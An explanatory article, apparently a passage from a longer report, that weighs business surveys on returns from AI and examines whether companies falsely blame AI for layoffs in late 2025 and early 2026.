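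The critics also pointed to conflicts of interest. Challapally and colleagues conclude that business AI fails mainly because it doesn't learn or remember. They recommend agents that do, and name NANDA's own framework among the solutions. Wiblin notes that all four worked on AI agents. Raynovich admits a bias in the other direction. His firm's database of more than 130 companies with gains from AI includes only success stories, so it can show that some companies benefit but not how many.

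By late October 2025, a Wharton report had found that 75% of companies already saw a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compared this with the NANDA team's figure of 95% seeing no return. PwC's 44% with at least one gain lies between the two results. The results probably differ largely because each team defined success differently, since companies' fortunes can't have changed that much in a few months. PwC's sample is also about 85 times as large as the set of organisations the NANDA team interviewed, so its 56% with no gain deserves far more weight than the 95%.

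The interviews are still of some interest as anecdotes about jobs. Challapally and colleagues found few layoffs due to AI. Companies that saved money mostly did so by ending contracts with outside suppliers. Some saved $2 million to $10 million a year by no longer outsourcing customer service and document processing, and some cut spending on creative agencies by 30%. Like Duolingo's policy on contractors, these cuts can put people out of work without a layoff announcement. In technology and media, more than 80% of the executives expected to hire fewer people within two years.

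### Teneo's survey of large public companies

Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives, surveyed more than 350 heads of public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, along with 400 investors, according to its *Executive Summary*. The survey ran from 14 October to 10 November 2025, almost the same weeks as PwC's. Only 28% of PwC's chief executives ran companies of that size, so Teneo's sample is closer to the employers whose layoffs made the news.

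In Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success*, the chief executives put the share of their companies' AI projects that had delivered a "tangible ROI" (return on investment) at 40% for administrative uses, 44% for internal uses and 39% for customer-facing uses. Tech.co's *CEOs Remain 'All-In' On AI, Despite Patchy Returns* reports this as fewer than half of projects having returned more than they cost.

Teneo's figure isn't directly comparable with PwC's 44%, because Teneo asked about projects and PwC asked about whole companies. If 100 companies each ran ten AI projects and four paid off at every company, Teneo's figure would be 40%. PwC's could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the four successes were large enough for each chief executive to notice a change in total revenue or costs. A 40% success rate can be a good result if the projects that work earn enough to cover the cost of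 those that don't.

Despite these results, 68% of chief executives in the same survey planned to spend more on AI in 2026. Only 16% of those running companies with revenue of $10 billion or more expected new AI projects to show a positive return within six months, compared with 53% of investors. The heads of large companies were therefore under pressure to show results from AI sooner than most of them expected.

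In Teneo's *AI*, the chapter on jobs, 67% of chief executives said that AI was increasing their entry-level headcount, and 58% said the same of senior leadership. It isn't clear whether they meant past or planned hiring, because the question asked how AI had changed their "hiring strategy", but Teneo also presents the answers as expectations for 2026. By contrast, in the survey of more than 1,000 executives, 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. Both results could be true, since a company can dismiss claims handlers while hiring junior programmers, and neither survey counted the jobs involved.

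## The survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, February 2026

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), released a month after PwC's results, is a survey of nearly 6,000 executives at firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Economists from central banks and universities asked them directly about jobs. About nine in ten said AI had not changed employment at their own firm over the past three years, and about as many said it had not changed productivity. They expected higher productivity and slightly fewer jobs over the next three years.

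### Who took part

The team added the same AI questions to four existing business surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed American firms in November 2025, and Macquarie University surveyed Australian firms in December. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, surveyed German firms in January 2026, and the Bank of England surveyed British firms from November to January. The American answers predate the January job cuts at Amazon, Pinterest and Dow. About 2,500 responses came from Germany, about 1,000 from the United States and 602 from Australia, which leaves somewhat under 2,000 for the United Kingdom. The samples are stratified, meaning that the organisers divide each country's firms into groups, for instance by industry and size, and draw firms from each group.

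The American and British organisers recruit executives by telephone, check their position and company, and then move them to an online panel. The executives are not paid, which Yotzov and colleagues consider an advantage because earlier research found that up to 80% of respondents in some paid online surveys of narrow groups were impostors. One reason executives take part is to maintain a relationship with their central bank.

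Some summaries loosely describe the respondents as thousands of chief executives. *The Impact of AI on Productivity* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the team's slides for a talk in March, uses the shorthand "6k CFO/CEOs" (a CFO is a chief financial officer). In the British panel, 64% of respondents between 2017 and 2025 were finance chiefs and 14% were chief executives. In the American panel, about 30% held none of the senior posts the team lists, so even "executives" overstates the seniority of some of them. Finance chiefs may be better than chief executives at judging staff numbers and sales, but they use AI less themselves. In Britain, 15% of chief executives used it for more than five hours a week, compared with 3% of finance chiefs.

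The weighting also affects what "nine in ten firms" means. In every country except Australia, the team weighted answers by employment, so a firm with 1,000 employees counts as much as ten firms with 100 each. The team writes that 89% of American firms saw no effect on employment, but more accurately, firms with 89% of the workers saw none. The four-country averages weight each country by its number of responses, so Germany counts about two and a half times as much as the United States, although the American workforce is more than three times larger.

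### The questions

The survey asked executives two questions about AI's past effects. One was "How has the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies affected the number of employees in ..." The other used the same wording but replaced "the number of employees" with "the volume of sales per employee". For each measure, a follow-up question asked how they expected AI to affect it over the next three years.

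Executives chose from five answers: a rise of more than 5%, a rise of less than 5%, no impact, a fall of less than 5%, and a fall of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the team counted the large effects as 7.5% and the small ones as 2.5%.

These questions would detect AI replacing workers more reliably than PwC's, because the cost of the software doesn't affect the answers. But they miss some financial gains. A firm that saves on legal fees, or raises its prices because AI improved its product, may sell no more per employee.

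A large layoff can also be a small share of a company's workforce. The 14,000 jobs Amazon cut in October 2025 were less than 1% of its total. Even if AI had caused all those cuts, the correct survey answer would have been a fall in employment of less than 5%, and an executive thinking in round numbers might have chosen "no impact".

### Effects over the past three years

| | All four | US | UK | Germany | Australia |
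|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| No effect on employment | over 90% | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% |
| No effect on productivity | 89% | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Average effect on employment | 0.00% | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% |

Australia had the lowest AI use but the largest share of firms reporting effects. Its results are unweighted and come from the smallest sample, so this finding is tentative.

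A firm counted as using AI if it used at least one of several technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. The most common was text generation with large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), used by 41% of firms. Over two-thirds of respondents used AI themselves in a typical working week, but the average across all respondents was 1.5 hours. Only 7% used it for more than five hours, and 28% didn't use it at all. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of 734 executives, also describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" at most firms.

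In the British panel, however, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% at the end of the year, and respondents' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The question about past effects covers the period since late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared, so for much of that period many of these firms probably had little AI that could have had an effect.

The averages include all the firms that reported no effect. Productivity rose by an average of 0.29% across all firms, which works out to about 2.6% among the 11% that reported any change, net of the few declines. That is modest over three years but large enough for a finance chief to notice.

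The employment average is less informative, because increases and decreases cancel out. In the United States, 11% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and the average effect was −0.09%. If all these effects were under 5%, about 7% of firms reported having fewer employees because of AI and about 4% reported having more. The split depends on how many effects were large, but either way, some American employers were already reporting that AI had reduced their staff.

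Among British industries, AI use ranged from 58% of firms in accommodation and food to 87% in professional and scientific services. Information and communications firms reported the largest productivity gain so far, 0.8%, while construction reported none. The largest falls in employment were 0.4%, in transport and storage and in accommodation and food. Among otherwise similar British firms, one with twice as many employees was about 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI.

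A US Census Bureau survey produced a similar result for jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. In response, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were similar for small and large firms. Two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI, 94.6% had reported no change.

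The share of American firms using AI is 18% in the Census survey and 78% in the Atlanta Fed's. TechInformed attributes the gap to weighting, since the Census figure counts every firm equally and large employers adopt AI earlier. Weighting is only part of the explanation, because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 26.6% of workers. Practically every larger firm would have to use AI for weighting alone to turn 18% into 78%. The Atlanta Fed's broad list of technologies probably accounts for some of the rest. Yotzov and colleagues also suspect that the Census survey often reaches junior staff who don't know what AI their firm uses.

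### "Over 80%" or "nine in ten"?

Versions of the paper differ on how many firms reported no effect. The abstract of the first version, from February, has "over 80%" reporting no impact on either employment or productivity. The abstract of the March revision has "nine-in-ten", but the Atlanta Fed's edition, dated 24 March, still has "over 80%".

The results had not changed. In the body of the February version, Yotzov and colleagues already reported that more than 90% of firms saw no effect on employment and 89% saw none on productivity. They don't explain why they reworded the abstract. The "over 80%" in the first abstract may have been the share of firms that saw no effect on either measure. Taking the employment figure as 90%, that share must lie between 79% and 89%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. "Over 80%" may also have been a cautious way to round the two figures. "Nine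 in ten" is more accurate for either measure on its own.

In August, Fortune used the present tense in its headline *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) for a result that appears to come from this survey, whose fieldwork had ended in January. The team planned another round for June 2026.

### Forecasts for the next three years

| Expected effect of AI | All four | US | UK | Germany | Australia |
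|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| Employment | −0.7% | −1.2% | −1.4% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| Output (calculated) | +0.8% | +1.1% | +0.5% | +0.8% | +1.0% |

The team did not ask about output, which is sales per employee (productivity) multiplied by the number of employees. For small changes, the percentage change in output is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in productivity and employment. A 1.44% rise in productivity and a 0.68% fall in employment therefore give a rise in output of about 0.76%.

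Still, 60% of executives predicted that AI would have no effect on productivity, and 63% predicted none on employment. The average forecast productivity gain of 1.4% therefore comes from a minority. A quarter of firms expected a gain of less than 5%, which adds about 0.6 points to the average (25% × 2.5). Another 12% expected more than 5%, which adds 0.9 points (12% × 7.5). This second figure depends heavily on the team's choice of 7.5% to represent "more than 5%", which has no upper limit. If those executives expected 15%, the average forecast would be about 2.3%.

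The American forecast is that AI will raise productivity by 2.3% over three years, or about 0.75% a year. In their March slides, Yotzov and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling productivity growth, which would be true only if productivity were otherwise growing at about 0.75% a year. American productivity has usually grown faster than that, though the forecast gain would still be a substantial improvement.

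Yotzov and colleagues support the forecasts by showing that these executives' predictions of ordinary sales and employment growth have tended to come true a year later, though only loosely. In one comparison, firms whose executives predicted employment growth 10 points higher than at other firms went on to grow about 5 points faster. Executives have also had far more practice forecasting next year's staff numbers than the effects of a new technology over three years.

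#### From percentages to jobs

The team converted the employment forecast into jobs by multiplying 0.7% by the roughly 250 million workers in the four countries. The result is 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028.

The multiplication is correct, but it applies an average dominated by German answers to a workforce that is mostly American. Using each country's own forecast would give a larger total of about 2.4 million lost jobs, with about 1.9 million in the United States, 460,000 in the United Kingdom and very few in Germany or Australia. This assumes roughly 160 million workers in the United States, 46 million in Germany, 34 million in the United Kingdom and 14 million in Australia.

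Both totals are rough because they extend private firms' forecasts to all workers, including government employees. Yotzov and colleagues also note that the executives predicted employment only at their own firms, while AI may create jobs at firms that don't exist yet. Higher incomes from productivity gains could also raise employment elsewhere.

Not all of these losses would be layoffs. In January 2026, the Bank of England asked some of the British executives who expected AI to reduce employment how that would happen. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more existing employees leaving. If American firms followed the same pattern, departures would account for about 630,000 of the 1.9 million jobs, or 210,000 a year. That is nearly four times the 54,836 AI-attributed job cuts in the Challenger count for 2025, although some people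 might leave voluntarily. The forecasts are compatible with a large increase in AI-attributed layoffs, even though the same executives had seen almost no effect so far.

#### Which firms expected job losses

Larger firms expected bigger reductions in employment. Among otherwise similar British firms, one with ten times as many employees forecast a fall almost half a percentage point larger. British executives' average forecast for the change in employment went from −0.8% in spring 2025 to −1.4% at the end of the year, while their productivity forecast rose from 1.5% to 1.9%.

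The industries that expected the greatest job losses differed from those that expected the greatest productivity gains. British wholesalers and retailers forecast a 2.0% fall in employment, and hotels and restaurants (accommodation and food) forecast a 1.8% fall. The largest productivity forecast, 2.8%, came from information and communications. Hotels and restaurants expected a productivity gain of only 1.2%, so by the team's method AI would reduce their output by about 0.6%. Such a fall is hard to explain as an effect of AI. The rough answer categories may have distorted the figures, but some executives may also have counted job losses they expected for other reasons.

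British firms that expected slower growth over the year ahead also expected AI to eliminate more jobs. When a firm's growth forecast was 10 points lower, the fall in employment it expected from AI was about half a point larger. This could also be AI-washing, if executives with falling orders think of the coming cuts as something AI will make possible. A more innocent explanation is that firms planning to replace staff with AI had already included those plans in their growth forecasts. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

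#### Employees expected more jobs

In December 2025 the team put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their employers by about 0.5% and productivity by 0.9% over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues contrast the 0.5% rise with the 0.7% fall that executives in all four countries predicted. In *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which published the paper, compares the employees with American executives. This comparison is fairer because the employees were all American. Those executives predicted a 1.2% fall, so the gap is about 1.7 percentage points.

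The employees used AI for 1.8 hours a week, slightly more than the executives did, so unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain their optimism. They may know better which of their tasks AI can do, but executives decide how many people to hire. The executives' employment forecast therefore partly reflects their own plans and probably deserves more weight.

### How the design differs from PwC's

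| | PwC's survey | Four-country survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4,454 chief executives | Nearly 6,000 executives, many of them finance chiefs |
| Coverage | 95 countries and territories | US, UK, Germany and Australia |
| Fieldwork | 30 September to 10 November 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Period | Past 12 months | Past three years and next three years |
| Effects of AI | Revenue and costs | Employment and volume of sales per employee |
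| Weighting by company size | No | Yes, by employment, except in Australia |
| Weighting of countries | By GDP | By number of responses |

The two surveys differ considerably on how many companies had seen an effect from AI, though commentators could cite both as evidence that it had achieved little. In PwC's survey, 44% of chief executives reported higher revenue or lower costs from AI within a single year. In the four-country survey, only 11% of firms reported any change in productivity over three years, and some of those reported a decline.

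Part of the gap comes from the questions, since a company can save on suppliers or raise its prices without selling more per employee. The choice of respondents may also contribute, because a chief executive who has promoted AI to investors has more reason to see its effects in revenue than a finance chief who uses it for an hour a week. Differences between the countries surveyed can't explain the whole gap. In PwC's British results, 21% of chief executives said AI had increased revenue, about twice the share of British firms that reported any effect on productivity.

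## Commentators set the weak returns against the layoffs, February 2026

In February 2026 some commentators used the surveys to question the layoffs attributed to AI. They argued that if most companies have gained nothing from AI, it can hardly be doing the work of the people they dismiss, so employers who blame it must have another reason. But few of that month's articles on AI-washing used PwC's results or the four-country survey. Most relied on a forecast by Forrester, a study of US occupations from the Budget Lab at Yale University, and the Challenger count.

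### Which articles used the surveys

On 1 February the Oman Observer reprinted a New York Times article on AI-washing. Fortune then ran five pieces on AI and jobs in under three weeks. On 2 February Rogelberg (2026) reported the Yale findings in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, and on 10 February Zillman wrote about layoffs at profitable companies. Rogelberg covered the four-country survey on 17 February in *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment* (2026). Two days later Fortune published *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026), about a remark by Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *The billion-dollar justification* (Stout, 2026), a commentary by the founder of an AI company.

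| Date | Article | Forrester | Yale | Challenger count | Survey of gains from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | New York Times text | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2 February | Rogelberg, on the Yale study | No | Yes | Yes | PwC |
| 10 February | Zillman | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| 17 February | Rogelberg, on the four-country survey | No | No | No | Four-country |
| 19 February | Rogelberg, on Altman | No | Yes | No | Four-country |
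| 19 February | Stout | No | No | Yes | None |

Four of the six articles cited the Yale study, and two of its authors also commented, Molly Kinder to the Times and Martha Gimbel to Fortune. The articles' agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

Rogelberg's article of 2 February cites PwC's figure near the end as a sign that AI adoption and productivity gains had been modest. Rogelberg wrote that 56% of companies were getting "nothing out of" AI, and Fortune (2026) had also used the word "nothing" when PwC released the survey. That is a stronger claim than the chief executives had made. They had reported neither lower costs nor higher revenue, as the accountancy magazine AB Magazine accurately wrote. Rogelberg didn't say what the 56% implied about layoffs, but the headline mentioned AI-washing, and readers could easily infer it.

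The article of 17 February discussed a different puzzle, the productivity paradox, in which a technology is widely used but productivity statistics show no gain from it. The economist Robert Solow observed this about computers in 1987. American productivity growth had slowed from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, and did not pick up until the 1990s. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw the same pattern in AI. Slok wrote that outside the seven largest technology companies there were "no signs of AI in profit margins or earnings expectations".

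Rogelberg did not discuss AI-attributed layoffs in that article, and the comparison with computers only partly helps critics of the layoffs. Slok thought AI might follow a "J-curve", in which companies spend heavily and perform worse before their results improve. If so, an employer who cuts staff because AI will do the work in five years may be right about the technology, but the J-curve does not support an employer's claim that AI is doing the work today.

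Two days later, Rogelberg cited the four-country survey in an article about AI-washing. Rogelberg wrote that accusations of AI-washing had gained traction because data on AI and jobs were a "muddied, inconclusive story". The article's first example was the survey's finding that nearly 90% of executives saw no effect on employment. ITPro's *Sam Altman just said what everyone is thinking about AI layoffs* also cited the survey that week, but for its weak productivity results, which it presented as a question about return on investment.

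Other writers used the surveys to make different points. Landymore, in *A Huge Survey of CEOs and Other Execs Just Found Something Damning*, cited the four-country survey, PwC's results and the 95% figure from 2025 to argue against AI's usefulness at work. Landymore also misreported the executives' forecast for employment as a 0.5% fall. The executives had forecast a 0.7% fall, and the employees a 0.5% rise. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article from early February, criticised AI layoffs but cited PwC's survey as evidence that companies should use AI to grow. The Next Web's *The people we left behind*, an opinion piece of 13 February, complained that people were losing their jobs "while AI gets most of the credit".

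In March, the investor site Barchart argued that if AI were replacing workers at scale, shareholders "would be salivating over massive productivity gains". It also cited the four-country finding that AI had not affected employment.

Critics sometimes chose odd examples of AI-washing, which requires an employer to blame AI. Rogelberg's article of 2 February opened with Amazon, which had attributed its latest cuts to bureaucracy. Zillman's two main cases were Amazon and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines that was cutting 1,700 jobs after a year in which sales rose 16%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company wanted to remove inefficient layers so that "engineers can be engineers again". Zillman accepted that neither company's layoffs seemed to be directly due to AI. HP or Dow would have tested the accusation better, because both had named AI.

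### Forrester's forecast

The Forrester report that the Times and Zillman cited came out on 13 January. J. P. Gownder, one of its two authors, summarised it in Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. The firm forecasts that AI and other automation will eliminate 10.4 million American jobs by 2030, or 6.1% of the total, and strongly influence another 20%. Generative AI accounts for half of the expected losses, up from 29% in Forrester's 2023 forecast.

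Other accounts misstated these numbers. Forrester's own press release attributed 6% of "total US job losses" to AI, and ITPro gave the 10 million as a worldwide figure. 10.4 million is 6.1% of about 170 million, roughly the number of jobs in the United States, so the percentage must be a share of US jobs.

Gownder writes that every week clients tell Forrester their chief executive is laying off 20% of staff and replacing them with AI, and ask how to do it. Nine times out of ten, these clients have no mature AI application for the work and haven't started on one. Gownder concludes that most of the layoffs are "financially driven and AI is just the scapegoat".

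The nine-out-of-ten figure comes from conversations with clients who needed help. A company whose AI already handled the work would have less reason to ask Forrester how to replace people with it, so the true share among all companies announcing AI layoffs is probably lower. The story also doesn't establish a financial motive, because a chief executive who orders cuts before looking for the software may sincerely believe that AI can do the job.

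Forrester also predicted that employers would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, once they discovered how hard it was to run the business without the workers they had cut. The firm sells advice on AI strategy and recommends its own measure of employees' readiness for AI, so it benefits if companies decide to train staff before cutting them.

Forrester was sceptical about the layoffs at the time, but its forecast still works out to about 2 million lost jobs a year, compared with fewer than 55,000 AI-attributed cuts in the Challenger count for 2025. The American executives in the four-country survey expected losses equivalent to about 1.9 million jobs over three years, a yearly rate about a third of Forrester's, though Forrester includes automation of every kind. Forrester's forecast total exceeds the 8.7 million jobs lost in the Great Recession, so its scepticism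 about the layoffs is weak evidence that fears about AI and jobs are exaggerated.

### The Yale study of occupations

The Yale team looked for signs of AI in national employment data by tracking the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations it could most easily take over should have been shrinking. Gimbel, Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee first published their results on 1 October 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, and the Budget Lab has updated them since.

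The team measured the change with a dissimilarity index. The standard form adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, counting rises and falls alike, and divides the total by two. Suppose bookkeepers fall from 10% of workers to 8%, nurses rise from 10% to 12%, and nothing else changes. The index is then 2 percentage points, meaning that 2% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

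The occupational mix had changed slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady for 33 months. Exposure means the proportion of a job's tasks on which ChatGPT could save significant time. Unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from highly exposed jobs, and those who did were not taking longer to find work.

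This is good evidence against mass displacement by late 2025, but it can't show whether a particular employer told the truth. Employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI that year, about 0.03% of the roughly 160 million people working in the United States. Even if AI had taken over all of those jobs, the index would have moved by no more than about 0.03 percentage points, too little to notice. The team acknowledged that its method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a house burning down.

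Rogelberg nevertheless wrote that the study suggested there was some truth to Amazon's claim that AI did not cause its layoffs. But Amazon's 30,000 cuts are far too few to affect the national figures, so the study is equally compatible with the claim being false.

#### Early-career workers

The strongest evidence that AI was having a limited effect on jobs came from a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University. The study showed a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment among most experienced workers held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson raised the figure to 16% three months later, according to Work Forward.

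Two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, objected that half of the decline had already appeared by June 2023. They thought it implausible that companies across the economy could have judged AI ready to replace junior staff, installed it and reorganised their work within about six months of ChatGPT's launch. Their timing argument is persuasive for the early part of the decline but applies much less to the later part. Although Google sells AI and has an interest in the answer, readers can check the dates themselves.

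The Yale team thought its results were consistent with AI contributing to unemployment among young workers, but also with a weak job market hurting them.

### What managers said about their own cuts

In December 2025, Resume.org, a site for job seekers, polled 1,000 American hiring managers. HR Dive reports that 59% said they presented layoffs or hiring slowdowns as the result of AI because that "plays better with stakeholders" than "the real reason", a lack of money. HRTechEdge reports that they emphasised AI "even when financial constraints are the primary driver". HRTechEdge's wording allows that AI could have been a secondary cause, while HR Dive's suggests that it was only an excuse.

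Either way, this is the most direct evidence of AI-washing in the February debate, because managers were describing their own conduct. The 59% figure covers hiring slowdowns as well as layoffs, so the share who had blamed AI for a layoff could be much lower. The result also casts doubt on the poll's finding that AI was the most common reason companies gave for expected layoffs, at 44%, ahead of reorganisation at 42% and budget constraints at 39%. If most managers play up AI when money is the problem, some of that 44% probably reflects financial problems too.

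Only 9% of the same managers said that AI had completely replaced people in certain roles, but 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. Another 45% saw little or no impact on staffing.

The other survey, by Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan, supplied the widely repeated finding that 60% of executives had cut staff in anticipation of AI. They published it in the Harvard Business Review in January, under an argument that companies were laying people off for AI's potential and not its performance. Tom's Hardware dates the survey to December. It covered 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*, and Work Forward quotes a fuller breakdown:

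| Response to AI | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Low to moderate headcount cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Large headcount cuts because of AI in use | 2% |

The 60% combines the first two rows of the table. In March, Davenport and Srinivasan's research group made a bolder claim in the title of a press release, Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The thirty comes from dividing 60% by 2%, but the 2% covers only large cuts. For large cuts alone, the figures are 21% and 2%, or about ten to one, which is still a big difference and supports Davenport and Srinivasan's main point.

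It is less clear how many of the cuts had happened. In Work Forward's quotation, executives "have already made" them, but HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the March report as referring to "actual or planned" reductions. The 60% is part of the 90% of organisations that had reduced staff or held back hiring, though HCAMag describes it as additional. The 90% corresponds to the sum of the first three rows (39 + 21 + 29 = 89).

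In the survey, 90% of organisations reported value from AI, half of them "a great deal" and half a moderate amount, which doesn't fit easily with the claim that companies gain nothing from it. But "value" is a looser term than revenue or costs, and most of it apparently came from older technology. Asked which type of AI was most valuable to them, 50% chose analytical AI, 40% chose rule-based automation and only 9% chose generative AI. A bank that has used software to detect fraud for fifteen years could report a great deal of value in this survey and still tell PwC that its costs hadn't changed recently.

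The 60% also seems hard to reconcile with the four-country survey, in which about nine in ten firms reported no effect on employment. The wording may explain part of the gap. The economists asked how the "adoption" of AI had affected staff numbers, and an executive who had dismissed people before adopting any AI could truthfully answer that it had had no effect. But the gap is too large for wording alone to explain, and the four-country survey's sampling and weighting make it the better guide to how common such cuts were.

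### Why an employer might blame AI

Most critics thought that employers were trying to please investors. Kinder told the Times that an executive who cuts jobs in anticipation of AI can signal, "I'm cutting-edge, I've adopted AI, and I've figured out savings," which is much more attractive than admitting that "the business is ailing". ITPro reported that Morgan Stanley suggested in January that companies were treating AI as a "license to reduce headcount". In the year to September 2025, 374 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI to investors on earnings calls, and most of them described its effects on their business as entirely positive.

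Investors don't always reward AI layoffs. Dow's shares fell 5.8% on the morning of its announcement. But an executive who expects investors to approve still has a motive to attribute layoffs to AI. The same pressure could also push a company to actually replace people with AI, so evidence that investors like AI layoffs doesn't show whether AI is replacing the workers or is only the stated reason for cutting them.

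A second suspicion was that companies were blaming AI for layoffs that resulted from hiring too many people during the pandemic. Technology companies had cut more than 700,000 jobs worldwide since 2022, according to the tracking site Layoffs.fyi, and the Times attributed much of this to overhiring. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics wrote in January that it suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Its evidence was the Challenger count, in which employers gave AI as the reason for only a small share of job cuts in 2025. The count doesn't show that the employers who did cite AI were wrong, so it was reasonable for Oxford Economics to express only a suspicion.

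Companies have also been fairly open about overhiring. Chris Martin, lead researcher at the employment site Glassdoor, described the layoffs at healthy companies as "a little bit of a hangover effect" from the earlier competition for staff, and noted that such companies talk openly about trimming bloat and removing layers of management. Amazon had done so. The SIEPR brief likewise names overhiring and the need for cash to invest in AI as likely causes of many layoffs, and says automation may be behind a few.

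Tariffs were the most political of the proposed explanations. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, quoted by Work Forward, wrote that blaming AI was "politically safer" than saying that unpredictable tariff policy had reduced hiring. Gimbel's broader list of things executives would rather not discuss with investors included tariffs, falling immigration and other uncertainty about policy. In Gimbel's parody of a chief executive's speech, the executive avoids confessing to mismanagement by saying that "the world is changing quickly" and that the company must "rightsize". The speech doesn't mention AI, so companies can evidently find a flattering explanation without it. Amazon's message to staff in October gave a similar explanation.

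Work Forward added two motives that had less to do with investors or politicians. Executives may link layoffs to AI to frighten the remaining employees into using it, an idea Work Forward credits to Diane Brady of Fortune. A technology company spending tens of billions of dollars on AI also needs to show customers that the product saves money, so "your workforce is the demo". The second motive would apply to Salesforce, though a company that sells AI also has more reason than most to make it work, and better access to the people who can fix it.

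All of these motives are plausible, but apart from the Resume.org poll the evidence for them consists of outsiders' inferences.

### Altman, Stout and the case for real displacement

The critics' best-known quotation came from Altman at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February. He told the television channel CNBC-TV18 that there was "some AI washing", with people "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". In the same sentence, he said there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". He expected the effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years and people to find new kinds of work.

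The headlines emphasized the first half of Altman's remark over the second. Rogelberg's described him as "confirming" that companies were AI-washing, and ITPro reported his belief that the practice explained "a significant portion" of AI layoffs. Altman had said, "I don't know what the exact percentage is", and named no company, so his remark is weak evidence. His statement that AI caused only some of the layoffs attributed to it also suits OpenAI, which would like customers to believe that its products can do real work but would prefer not to be blamed for unpopular layoffs.

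Stout argued that Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had raised billions of dollars but their companies had not earned enough to justify it. A tool that makes people 20% faster would not justify such sums either, Stout said, so the companies promised to transform the whole labour market, while continuing to hire thousands of engineers. Stout thought the real victims were older software companies that charge for each user, because AI tools were making their products less necessary.

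Stout was referring to the return investors earn from companies such as OpenAI, which neither PwC nor the four-country survey measured. An AI company can lose money on a tool that saves its customers a lot of money, particularly if competition keeps the price low. Stout also runs a rival firm, webAI, and recommends putting AI "in the hands of individuals and organizations" instead of in distant systems. The point about incentives is reasonable, but it applies to people who predict job losses, and most employers announcing layoffs were buying AI rather than selling it.

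In the Financial Times that month, Brynjolfsson argued that there were signs companies were starting to "harvest" their investment in AI. The official count of jobs added in 2025 had been lowered to 181,000, while estimates put fourth-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.7%. Output per worker goes up when output rises quickly and employment hardly rises, and Brynjolfsson calculated that American productivity rose 2.7% in 2025. These figures don't show that AI was the cause, and the four-country survey gives some reason to doubt it, because American executives credited AI with raising their productivity by only 0.24% over three years.

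Gimbel did not rule out a change either. Gimbel told Rogelberg that during the first Industrial Revolution, trade restrictions in the Napoleonic Wars had pushed mill owners to invest in machines that displaced weavers, and that a recession might similarly push companies to adopt AI. Weak sales and AI would then no longer be competing explanations for a layoff, because weak sales would have led the company to adopt AI.

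Some employers kept hiring junior staff even though they thought AI could do junior work. Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, said in February that the company would triple its hiring of young people. She said AI could automate some of their tasks, but IBM would later run short of middle managers without these hires.

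## Do weak average returns show that the layoffs were not caused by AI?

Commentators who used the surveys to question the layoffs rarely spelled out their reasoning. In full, the argument runs as follows:

- By late 2025, most companies had gained little or nothing from AI.
- The companies that blamed AI for job cuts were like most companies.
- If AI had been doing the work of the people they dismissed, those companies would have gained from it.
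- So at most of those companies, AI was not doing the work.
- An employer who blames AI when AI isn't doing the work must have some other reason for the cuts.
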